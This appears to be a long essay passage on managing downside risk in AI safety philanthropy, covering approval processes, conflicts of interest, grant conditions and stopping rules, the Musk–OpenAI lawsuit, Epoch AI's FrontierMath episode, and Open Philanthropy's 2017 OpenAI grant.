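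**Adjusting for the curse** does not require contact with other funders. A funder can ask what it would think of a project if it knew that every other funder had refused it, and require a stronger case accordingly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if projects' true values and funders' errors both typically vary by one unit, two funders who can each act alone should require an estimate above 0.54 units, and four should require one above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post on the same model, warns against assuming that the curse affects every kind of agent. Funders who know how fallible they are can avoid much of it. But few grantmakers could say how large their typical error is, so in practice adjusting means being more reluctant to fund projects that others have refused.

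**Deferring to others** goes further. A funder may keep its own opinion of a project but act on the group's decision, for example by accepting a majority vote or by imagining how one would turn out. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group could even agree to let its tallest member decide. This would remove the bias towards action, but that person could still make mistakes.

In AI safety, the obvious funder to defer to is the largest, Coefficient Giving. If every other funder did so, the chance of a harmful project going ahead in the example would fall from 67 to 20 percent. But the chance of a good project going unfunded would rise from almost nothing to 20 percent, because a project that Coefficient Giving misjudged would have nowhere else to go. Applicants would also have a strong reason not to criticise the only organisation that could fund them, and no other funder would make the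 grants that might prove it wrong. Smaller funders are useful partly because they disagree with Coefficient Giving, and having them all defer to it would give one organisation too much power, however careful its staff.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the more general objection that many of the people who now get credit for progress acted alone against the opinion of their time. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, emphasizes their admission that history does not clearly support them. Against the objection, Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because other pressures, such as deference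 to the Church, held people back too much.

According to this reply, the answer depends on which way a field already leans. In AI safety, budgets are growing faster than the staff who assess proposals, new donors are about to arrive, and grantmakers win praise for finding projects that others missed. All of this pushes funders towards saying yes, so the curse is probably a bigger danger here than excessive conformity, at least for projects that nobody could undo.

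### Speed against care

Coefficient Giving has been making grants easier to approve. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved one recent grant 12 days after the first conversation. It provided an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

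The organisation gives several reasons for the hurry. AI systems powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. Grantees need time to hire and plan, so it considers money now worth more to them than money in two years. It also wants them to be ready to use the donations that may soon flow into the field. And it has too few staff, so every extra week on one grant delays another. In the recruitment post, the organisation expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Over 230 working days, $100 million is about $435,000 a day.

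Delaying a grant loses some of its benefit, and a funder can compare that loss with what further checks might find. Suppose that waiting a month would lose 2 units of benefit, and that a month of checks has a 1 percent chance of revealing that the project would do serious harm. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the harm is greater than 2 / 0.01, or 200 units. A grant to build and release powerful tools might do that much harm, but very few grants for training courses or conferences could, so a funder should decide those quickly.

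The mathematicians' institute is probably closer to the first kind. The main risk is that some of the mathematicians go on to make AI systems more capable. Twelve days is long enough to ask Tsimerman how he would discourage that. Because this was an initial grant, Coefficient Giving can also review the institute again before giving it more money.

The argument from urgency is less convincing for grants that could go badly wrong. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a funder also has less time to notice and correct a mistake. New donors may copy Coefficient Giving's choices because they assume its staff have checked them thoroughly, so a mistake could attract more money than the original grant.

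A second approver also adds less protection than it seems to, because the approver mostly knows what the investigator has written. If the investigator and the approver each had an independent 20 percent chance of missing a serious problem, both would miss it 4 percent of the time. If the approver could catch only half of the problems the investigator missed, both would miss it 10 percent of the time. For its riskiest grants, a funder would do better to add a third person who talks to the applicant separately and whose job is to find the strongest reason to refuse.

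One reader of the recruitment post, who had sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the staff shortage was real. The fund's temporary evaluators spend a month or two reviewing applications and then direct millions of dollars, mostly using common sense. The reader argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

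The team leader from Coefficient Giving replied that his staff increasingly look for gaps in the field, design organisations to fill them and recruit the founders, which takes far more time than choosing among applications. This explains the shortage. But a grantmaker who has thought up an organisation and found its founder is poorly placed to judge impartially whether it might do harm, so the second approver matters more for these grants than for ordinary applications.

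### Written rubrics and outside experience

Critics have also objected to how AI safety funders reach their decisions. The most detailed complaint, from 2025, came from the head of an AI policy advocacy group that several of the funders had turned down. He had spent five years refereeing competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 American counties. In those competitions, a written rubric set out exactly how applicants could earn points, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as they had promised. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't count, and everyone could see the results.

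The AI safety funders sent him polite letters without scores. Open Philanthropy published criteria for its AI governance grants, including whether applicants understood the risks of their work, but its letter to him did not address each one. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund has formal criteria, and he responded with examples of foundations that do. He also checked the public biographies of grantmaking staff at five AI safety funders and found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a foundation outside effective altruism.

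His argument for rubrics is a good one, although he had an obvious interest in the matter because his group closed for lack of money. A grantmaker without written criteria can favour a familiar kind of project, or a likeable applicant, without noticing. A single score from −5 to +5 doesn't prevent this, because it records a general impression without showing what went into it. He would let funders overrule the rubric as long as they wrote down why, which answers the worry that rubrics are too rigid.

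One grantmaker objected that applicants would tailor their work to score well. For instance, if a funder counts meetings with members of Congress, an advocacy group can arrange hundreds of useless ones. The grantmaker suggested scoring the quality of the meetings too. That helps, but it makes the rubric longer and requires reviewers to use the judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace.

A bigger difficulty for downside risk is that most of his examples of things to count, such as meetings, papers and citations, measure whether a project delivers what it promised. The invented benchmark would score very well on them, and a popular dataset of recordings would score even better. A useful rubric for risky grants would have to score harm separately. For example, reviewers could rate the worst plausible outcome from 0 (wasted money) to 3 (irreversible harm to many people). Any proposal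 rated 3 would go to an outside reviewer, whatever its other scores.

Experience at other foundations would also be of limited help. Someone who has run a large grants programme knows how to write criteria, record decisions and tell a disappointed applicant the reason. They might not know that a developer could train on the recordings. For that, a funder needs engineers and security specialists. If it can't employ them, it can pay them for a few days' work on the proposals that need it. If reviewers have made forecasts about past grants, the funder can also give more weight to the reviewers whose forecasts were right.

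### Conflicts of interest

AI safety is still a small field, the kind in which Karnofsky was willing to accept some conflicts of interest. Reviewers and applicants may have worked together or shared a house, or may hope to become colleagues. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, for example, involved close personal ties between people at the two organisations. Without a conflict-of-interest rule, friends would approve each other's grants, but a rule that removed everyone with any connection would leave reviewers who know little about the work.

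The earlier evaluator's account of the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes a practical compromise on conflicts of interest. Evaluators looked through the list of applicants and declared their conflicts at the start, then voted on which conflicts counted. An evaluator with a conflict could answer the others' questions about the applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant.

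Reviewers should declare a conflict before they read the proposal, because afterwards they may have formed a view they want to defend. The declaration should cover money, family, close friendship, recent or likely future employment, and rivalry, since a reviewer can also have a reason to block a competitor's project. If only two people approve a grant, neither should have a conflict. If the field is too small for that, the funder should find an outsider to be one of the two.

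The evaluator added that a conflict of interest mattered less than one might expect, because the other evaluators could fund the applicant instead. That reassures the applicant, but it means the recusal does little to protect anyone else. The colleagues who take over may have heard about the project mainly from the person who stepped aside. They should get at least one opinion from somebody the applicant did not suggest.

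Reviewers can also find it hard to criticise a colleague's project, because they may have to work with that colleague for years. At Stanford, panellists write their first comments anonymously, and the panel's chairs handle the difficult conversations. Anonymity makes it easier for reviewers to be frank, but it also makes conflicts of interest harder for outsiders to spot. Three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve evaluators in 2025 kept their names private, so the public cannot check whom they know. A funder that allows reviewers to remain anonymous can still publish, for each grant, how many stepped aside and what kind of tie each had.

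Shares in AI companies need stricter treatment than friendships, because a grant can affect the shares' value even if the recipient has no link to the company. A reviewer who owns shares in an AI developer might gain from a grant that speeds up its research, or lose from one that pays for a campaign to regulate it, so they should not decide on either. If the donor behind the fund owns the shares, nobody can ask the donor to give up control of their own money, but the funder can publish the holding and let people without shares make the decisions that affect it.

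## Grant terms, monitoring and stopping

Reviewers often approve a risky project on condition that the applicant changes something. If the condition appears only in the reviewers' notes, the recipient may forget it within a year. The funder should write the condition, and what happens if the recipient breaks it, into the grant agreement before paying anything, when the recipient has most reason to agree.

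### Six terms to consider

In the earlier hypothetical example of a benchmark of AI research ability, the university laboratory wants $2 million over two years. The funder will pay if the laboratory keeps most of the tasks and all the recordings of experts private.

A restricted purpose limits the money to work that the agreement describes. Here it could cover writing tasks, testing agents and publishing scores, but not improving the agents. This prevents the project from drifting into capabilities work through a series of small, reasonable decisions. However, the laboratory has to keep separate accounts and ask permission to pursue a better idea partway through. The restriction fails if the wording is loose, since "research on AI safety" would cover nearly anything the laboratory does. It also applies only to this grant, so the laboratory could still improve its agents with other money.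 If the funder mainly fears one act, such as the sale of the recordings, it should forbid that act outright, regardless of who funds the work.

A funder that pays in stages, say $500,000 every six months, can stop a project that goes wrong without having to ask for money back. This makes it harder for the laboratory to recruit, because it can't safely promise a researcher a two-year job when it has only six months' funding. Staging doesn't work if the payments depend only on delivery. A laboratory could finish a benchmark on time and pass every check even if every developer then trains on it, so at least one payment should depend on a new review of the risks. The funder also loses its leverage after the last payment, although the recordings may stay valuable for years.

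Limits on publication can keep a dangerous method or dataset from becoming public. They are a serious burden for academics, whose careers depend on papers. Many American universities also refuse such limits, partly because a university that accepts them can lose an exemption from export controls. Limits fail when staff leave and take the knowledge with them, and they can hide poor work from critics. A narrow limit is easier to accept. The agreement lists the items that stay private, leaves everything else free to publish, and gives a reviewer 30 days to object to a draft. It should also name an outsider to settle disagreements, because a funder that can veto papers may use that power to block one that embarrasses it.

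A duty to report incidents lets the funder hear about an accident from the laboratory before it reaches the news. Reporting takes staff time and carries some legal risk, since a written report may be used in a lawsuit. The duty fails when the laboratory doesn't notice an incident, or notices but stays silent for fear of losing its funding. The agreement can define incidents concretely, such as an agent contacting a computer outside the test, and promise that the funder will never end the grant solely because of a prompt and honest report.

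A grant agreement can require the recipient to give notice, say 30 days, before it changes its stated purpose, converts to a business or hands control to somebody else. This matters most for organisations that might turn into companies. The requirement puts almost no burden on a stable charity, though it could delay an urgent deal. If the funder has no payments left to withhold, it may be able to do little except complain when it receives notice. For AI work, the events that require notice should include any new funding that comes with secrecy requirements or rights over data.

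A right to stop lets the funder cancel the remaining payments, so the recipient risks losing its budget. When the right fails, it is usually because the funder never uses it. People its staff know would lose their jobs, and somebody would have to admit a mistake. If the agreement promises three months' salaries for an orderly closure, the recipient risks less and the funder will find the right easier to use. Even then, stopping affects only future work and cannot undo what the recipient has already published.

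A recipient with other funding offers can refuse all of these conditions. A university laboratory will probably accept most of them, but a frontier developer with investors waiting might accept none, so funders usually get weaker terms from the recipients that could do more damage.

### What US tax law adds

American law already requires some terms from private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one person, family or company. When a private foundation makes a grant to an organisation that isn't a public charity, such as an AI company, section 4945 of the tax code generally requires it to exercise "expenditure responsibility". The foundation has to do four things:

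1. Before paying, it looks into the recipient's managers, history and past conduct, closely enough to satisfy a reasonable person that the recipient will use the money properly.
2. It obtains a signed agreement. The recipient promises to spend the money only on the grant's purposes, repay anything it spends otherwise, keep records, report every year, and not use the money for lobbying or elections.
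3. It collects those reports and tells the Internal Revenue Service about the grant each year until the recipient has accounted for the money.
4. If the recipient diverts money, it takes reasonable steps to recover it and holds back further payments until it has assurances that this won't happen again.

A company that receives such a grant must also keep the money in a separate fund for charitable purposes. A foundation that skips these steps owes a tax of 20 percent of the grant, or $400,000 on a $2 million grant. If it doesn't correct the failure in time, it owes a further tax equal to the full grant. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe tax themselves. The same duties apply when a foundation invests in a company for a charitable purpose instead of making a grant.

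These duties, like ordinary due diligence, don't cover what other people do with the results. But since the foundation has to draw up a detailed agreement anyway, it can add terms about downstream effects with little extra work. Individuals who give their own money directly don't have these duties, so they aren't required to put anything in writing.

### Musk's donations to OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He says he was supporting a charity that would develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, and that two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned it into a business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

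Musk sued in August 2024. By November his complaint contained 26 claims, but he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two (Fortune, 2026). One was unjust enrichment, the allegation that the defendants had kept money they had no right to. The other was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient accepts a duty to use it for that purpose.

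No signed agreement set out such a duty, so the court first had to consider whether Musk's communications with Altman and Brockman had created a trust (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors heard three weeks of testimony about who had said what in OpenAI's first years. Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about his journal, in which Brockman had written that starting a for-profit and cutting Musk out would be "morally bankrupt" (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company and stopped funding it when they refused.

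On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so it was too late if he already knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that its for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

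Musk announced the next day that he would appeal, and some headlines reported this as an actual appeal. A party normally has to wait for a final judgment on the whole case before appealing, and his competition law claims are still before the same judge. He asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the part he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reports that, as of 10 August, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. His company xAI went to the appeals court in July, but in a separate case about trade secrets. The dispute could still end in a settlement, because the judge appointed a mediator for the whole case in July.

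A written contract would have spared the court most of the argument about what the parties had promised, though it might not have won Musk the case, since contract claims have deadlines too. Fortune (2025) reported that, under an earlier ruling in the case, a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to convert, and a trial would have to settle whether Musk had one. A clause requiring notice of any for-profit arm would also have given him a dated letter in 2019 and a clear moment to object.

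Funders who monitor their grants closely should pay particular attention to the deadline for suing. A funder that learns of a breach and waits to see what happens may be using up its time to sue. Whoever reads the recipient's reports should tell a lawyer about any possible breach the same week, even if the funder doesn't want to go to court.

### Who else can enforce a charity's purpose

A donor who hasn't reserved rights in writing usually can't enforce a charity's purpose in an American court. Enforcement is mainly the job of the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, so the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries as "all of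 humanity".

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both objected to parts of the plan. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the restructuring for more than a year, with help from outside lawyers and an investment bank. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October both attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead with conditions.

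The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a good model for anyone drafting grant terms, because it ties general promises to specific powers and dates:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.
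- Senior people from the company meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee do so twice a year.
- The nonprofit gives at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a cut in the nonprofit's own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The attorney general can hire experts to examine those changes, at the nonprofit's expense. A notice that leaves out required information doesn't count, so OpenAI can't start the 21 days with a one-line letter.
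- Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

A coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring judged the final version substantially better than the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but nearly the same people sat on both boards, so they would largely be dismissing themselves. The full scope of the safety committee's powers seems to depend on an unpublished document from September 2024. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to want the company to move quickly.

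Like notice in a grant agreement, the notice period is weak because it doesn't come with a veto. California gets three weeks to study a change and, if necessary, go to court. The nonprofit also keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

Still, the two attorneys general got much further than Musk. They had legal authority over the charity, acted before the change took effect, and put the result in writing. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* similarly concludes from the verdict that private individuals are a poor means of holding nonprofits to their purpose.

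Most funders should not count on similar help. OpenAI's nonprofit ended up with a stake worth about $130 billion, which justified a year of work by two states. An attorney general is unlikely to spend a month on a $2 million benchmark. The agreement also binds only OpenAI and the state, so a past donor who thinks that OpenAI has broken it can complain to the attorney general but has no rights under it. Any funder that wants to enforce a promise itself needs to be a party to the contract that contains it. (A board seat is another way to get influence, and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with one.)

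### Predictions, reviews and triggers

Grant terms are of little use if nobody checks whether the recipient is keeping them. Most grants come with an annual report, but the recipient writes it to describe what the project has achieved. To monitor downside risk, the funder has to look for the early signs of harm it listed before making the grant.

The funder can start by writing down predictions with dates and probabilities. For the benchmark, the investigator might put a 20 percent chance on a developer asking for the private tasks within a year, a 10 percent chance on a senior researcher leaving for a developer within two years, and a 5 percent chance on any of the recordings leaking. Over many grants, the funder can learn how accurate its predictions are. They are also useful on a single grant, because after a leak, people who wrote "5 percent" find it harder to claim that they always expected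 one and that it doesn't matter.

The grant agreement should set dates for reviews, preferably about a month before each payment. Otherwise the funder will put them off until it has time, and in a busy year it may not hold them at all. The reviewer should be someone who did not recommend the grant, and should ask whether the funder would make the same grant today, given what it now knows. A reviewer who checks only whether the project is on schedule will not notice if it has become dangerous.

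Some events can't wait for the next review, so the funder and the recipient should agree in advance on a list of events that pause the work. A good trigger is much more likely to happen if the harm is under way than if it isn't. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that developers are training on close copies of the benchmark. If they are, there is a 60 percent chance that one of them will ask the laboratory for more tasks. If they aren't, there is still a 10 percent chance, because some developers will ask out of ordinary interest. Once a request arrives, the chance that developers are training on copies becomes

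(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4.

The request for more tasks raises the chance that the developer is training on copies from 10 to 40 percent. That is a good reason to pause the grant and find out more, but not to end it, since the innocent explanation is still more likely. If developers who weren't training on copies asked for more tasks 50 percent of the time, the same request would raise the chance only to about 12 percent and would be useless as a trigger for a pause.

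Agreeing on the list beforehand also makes the later conversation less painful. The programme officer doesn't have to accuse anyone, because both sides have already decided that this event means a pause.

### A stopping rule for a three-year grant

Suppose the laboratory finishes the benchmark and asks for another $3 million to keep it up to date for three years. The funder will pay $1 million at the start of each year. The stopping rule in the agreement could read as follows:

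1. The laboratory will tell the funder within five working days if:
   - an AI developer asks to see, buy or license the private tasks or the recordings;
   - anyone without permission gains access to them;
   - an agent contacts a computer outside the test system;
   - anyone offers the laboratory money in return for secrecy or rights over the data; or
   - the project leader, or any two senior researchers, decide to leave.
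2. After any of these events, the laboratory will not share private material or run new tests until the funder agrees in writing. The funder will keep paying salaries during the pause, for up to 90 days.
3. Within 30 days, a reviewer who did not recommend the grant, and whom both sides accepted at the start, will advise the funder to resume the work, change it or end it.
4. If the funder has not decided to resume the work by day 90, the grant ends.
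5. The grant ends immediately if the laboratory publishes, sells or licenses the recordings without permission.
6. If the grant ends under clause 4, the funder will pay three further months of salaries. However the grant ends, the laboratory will keep the private material secret for five years after the last payment.
7. An honest report under clause 1 is never in itself a reason to end the grant.

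Clause 4 matters most because it ends the grant unless the funder acts, so anyone who wants the grant to continue has to make the case. Under most agreements, a project continues unless somebody acts to stop it, so a busy or embarrassed funder keeps paying. A good project could end under clause 4 because the funder was slow, so the reviewer has 30 days and the funder has another 60.

Suppose a developer offers $500,000 for the recordings in month 14. The laboratory reports the offer and pauses its work. The reviewer asks how the developer heard about the recordings, checks that none have leaked, and advises the funder to let the work resume if the laboratory declines. The laboratory can easily decline, because it would lose its last $1 million by accepting.

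If the same offer arrives in month 26, the funder will already have made its last payment, so only the promise in clause 6 will protect the recordings. To enforce it, the funder would have to be willing to sue, and to do so before the recordings are sold. It would be safer for a trusted third party to own the recordings from the start and let the laboratory use them, because the laboratory couldn't then sell them.

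The rule also depends on the laboratory's staff being honest. A researcher who plans to leave may not mention it until the new company is already set up. The funder can reduce this risk by speaking to junior staff as well as the project leader, and by searching developers' publications for the benchmark's name. But it can't remove the risk without monitoring researchers more closely than good researchers would accept.

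### Two surprises at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a non-profit whose main funders included Open Philanthropy, surprised its supporters twice within six months, although nobody accused it of wasting their money.

In November 2024, Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and extremely difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and the best AI models of the time solved less than 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

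OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. In January 2025 a user of the LessWrong forum pointed this out, and critics raised several complaints. Many of the mathematicians had not known whom they were working for, and some said they might have refused. OpenAI's score was hard to trust when the company had the answers. People worried about AI risk had also unknowingly helped a frontier developer measure its own progress, and perhaps speed it up.

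Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

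The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems for its higher December score, and that the public model was not the one announced then. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but if it had, Epoch would have had only a spoken promise to rely on and, like Musk, would have struggled to prove what the two sides had agreed.

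The other surprise also came in April 2025, when Besiroglu left with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces in which developers can train AI agents, and its stated goal is to automate all work. Oliver Habryka, the RLHF critic mentioned earlier, wrote that this seemed roughly to confirm that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier capabilities work. The founders believed that full automation would make people far richer.

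In Epoch's defence, Mechanize is a separate company, and Epoch presents itself as a source of evidence about AI, not as a campaign to slow it down. An institute also can't choose what its former staff believe. Habryka's conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The departure of three people shows that they had skills a capabilities company could use, but it doesn't show that Epoch's published work sped up AI development.

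A funder could have foreseen some of this, because Barnett had argued publicly in 2023 against a long pause in AI development. But it would have been hard to prevent. Nearly all contracts that forbid people to join a competitor are unenforceable in California, where many AI companies are based, and such a contract would also stop researchers from moving between safety groups. A funder can more reasonably ask for notice when senior staff leave, and make sure that they don't take unpublished data or test problems with them.

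Coefficient Giving has since renewed its support for Epoch with a grant of $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. That is about $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, expanding its work on benchmarks and data, and adding programmes on the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving's announcement calls Epoch "a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI" but does not mention OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath or the founding of Mechanize.

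The renewal is defensible because governments and the public need independent measurements more than they did in 2024, few groups can supply them, and Epoch openly admitted its mistake over FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving may also have dealt with both episodes privately. But it should have published its conclusions and any terms it added, because a grant this large will pay for more test problems that developers want and for training more people they would like to hire.

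Two terms would be worth including in any grant of this kind. Epoch would tell contributors, before they start work, who is paying for a benchmark and who can see the answers. It would also get in writing any promise not to train on the problems. These terms would have let the mathematicians decide whether to write problems for OpenAI, though they would not have kept Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett at Epoch.

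## The 2017 grant to OpenAI, step by step

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit just over a year old. The grant would provide $10 million a year for three years as general support. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the grant on the same terms.

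The grant was very large for the field at the time. The blogger Ben Hoffman calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that it was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy granted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million, an eighth as much, also over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017).

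Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its decision publicly because the grant was large and its structure unusual. It thought that a few organisations outside universities and government might build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and it wanted to be close to one of them. It expected the money alone to do some good, but wrote that the case "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. In the formula for estimating a grant's value, nearly all of the expected benefit therefore came from I, the funder's influence over the recipient.

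### The published case

When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks from AI, but might also increase them if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to the second view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some later.

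It did not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI, although it noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. It even treated possible fast progress as a reason for the grant, arguing that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, so a funder should get close to it early. This reasoning assumes that the grant would not affect the arrival date. If the funder's money and approval help bring that date forward, the same facts also count against the grant.

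Open Philanthropy treated legitimacy and recruitment only as benefits. It hoped that a leading laboratory with a serious interest in safety would make safety research respectable and create jobs in it. It did not mention that its own name might make OpenAI more respectable, or that people who joined OpenAI for its safety work might end up building more capable systems.

Open Philanthropy looked for organisations that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. These criteria in effect favoured frontier developers, the opposite of a rule against funding them. OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Vicarious, another AI company, might also have qualified, but it published too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident.

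A smaller grant for a specific purpose was a more realistic alternative than funding DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014 and which didn't need a charity's money. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a board seat. It argued that a close relationship would help it respond to many possible futures, while any one line of research would suit only some of them. That is a fair argument for the seat, but it doesn't explain why the money had to be unrestricted.

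Open Philanthropy's only comments on whether others would have supplied the money were that OpenAI had significant funding from elsewhere and that Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its own share. It did not estimate what OpenAI would do without the grant.

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years. The reviewers would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups, and whether the two organisations still agreed about the risks. Faster progress by OpenAI towards transformative AI might have worried a cautious funder, but under the second question it would have counted as a reason to continue.

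The test for renewal was whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. Under that wording, Open Philanthropy could renew the grant even if it thought OpenAI was harmful, as long as it believed its own director was making OpenAI less harmful. That would be hard for outsiders to check and hard for the director to judge impartially.

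### Friends, advisers and housemates

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its own technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela, who joined OpenAI the following year.

Few funders would have published this, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for doing so. It said the existing relationships were an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate. Such ties were hard to avoid, since very few people in 2017 understood both AI research and its dangers.

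But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove its effect on the decision. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates largely on the advice of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. The advisers may have been right, since OpenAI did become very important. Still, people tend to think their own employer is important, and they may find it hard to tell a friend that joining its board would be a mistake.

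Open Philanthropy also consulted other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories, but did not name them or report their opinions. It also did not say publicly whether anyone without ties to OpenAI had to approve the grant. Karnofsky was taking the seat himself, so he could not sensibly have stepped aside altogether. But someone else could have written the case against the grant, and a board member or outside reviewer with no friends at OpenAI could have decided whether Karnofsky had answered it.

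### Unpublished or unconsidered?

Open Philanthropy may have considered risks that its public explanation leaves out. It published a summary, and wrote that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, so it would have been an awkward place to list the ways OpenAI might endanger the world. In January 2023 Karnofsky told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that Open Philanthropy often tries very hard to understand the downsides before large decisions. He thought it irresponsible to act on a mistaken theory when a little more research would have exposed the mistake.

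The table sets the main gaps beside the public evidence that Open Philanthropy considered them.

| Missing from the 2017 explanation | Evidence that Open Philanthropy considered it anyway |
|---|---|
| An estimate of harm from faster AI progress | Only Karnofsky's general description of how it makes large decisions |
| What OpenAI would do without the money | It knew OpenAI had other large donors |
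| The cost of appearing to endorse OpenAI | None, though Hoffman raised it within weeks |
| A rule for stopping the payments | It planned yearly reviews, and the grant agreement, which is not public, may contain such a rule |
| A review by people without ties to OpenAI | It consulted other organisations, which it did not name |

Open Philanthropy's staff probably discussed whether the grant would speed up AI progress and judged the effect minor or outweighed by the benefits. They worked on AI risk full time, and the worry was already familiar, since Amodei had raised it with Jaan Tallinn in 2011. But if a judgement stays private, outsiders cannot point out mistakes in it before the money goes out, and nobody can later compare the estimate with events. A rough published figure, such as "we expect this to bring transformative AI forward by less than a week", would have helped with both.

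A private stopping rule can work as long as the recipient knows about it. If only Karnofsky knew the rule, it would have depended on his willingness to cut off money to an organisation he was helping to run as a director.

### How the seat ended

John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages. At the end of 2017, Karnofsky was one of six directors, and the other five were co-founders or staff of OpenAI. At the end of 2020, he was one of eight directors.

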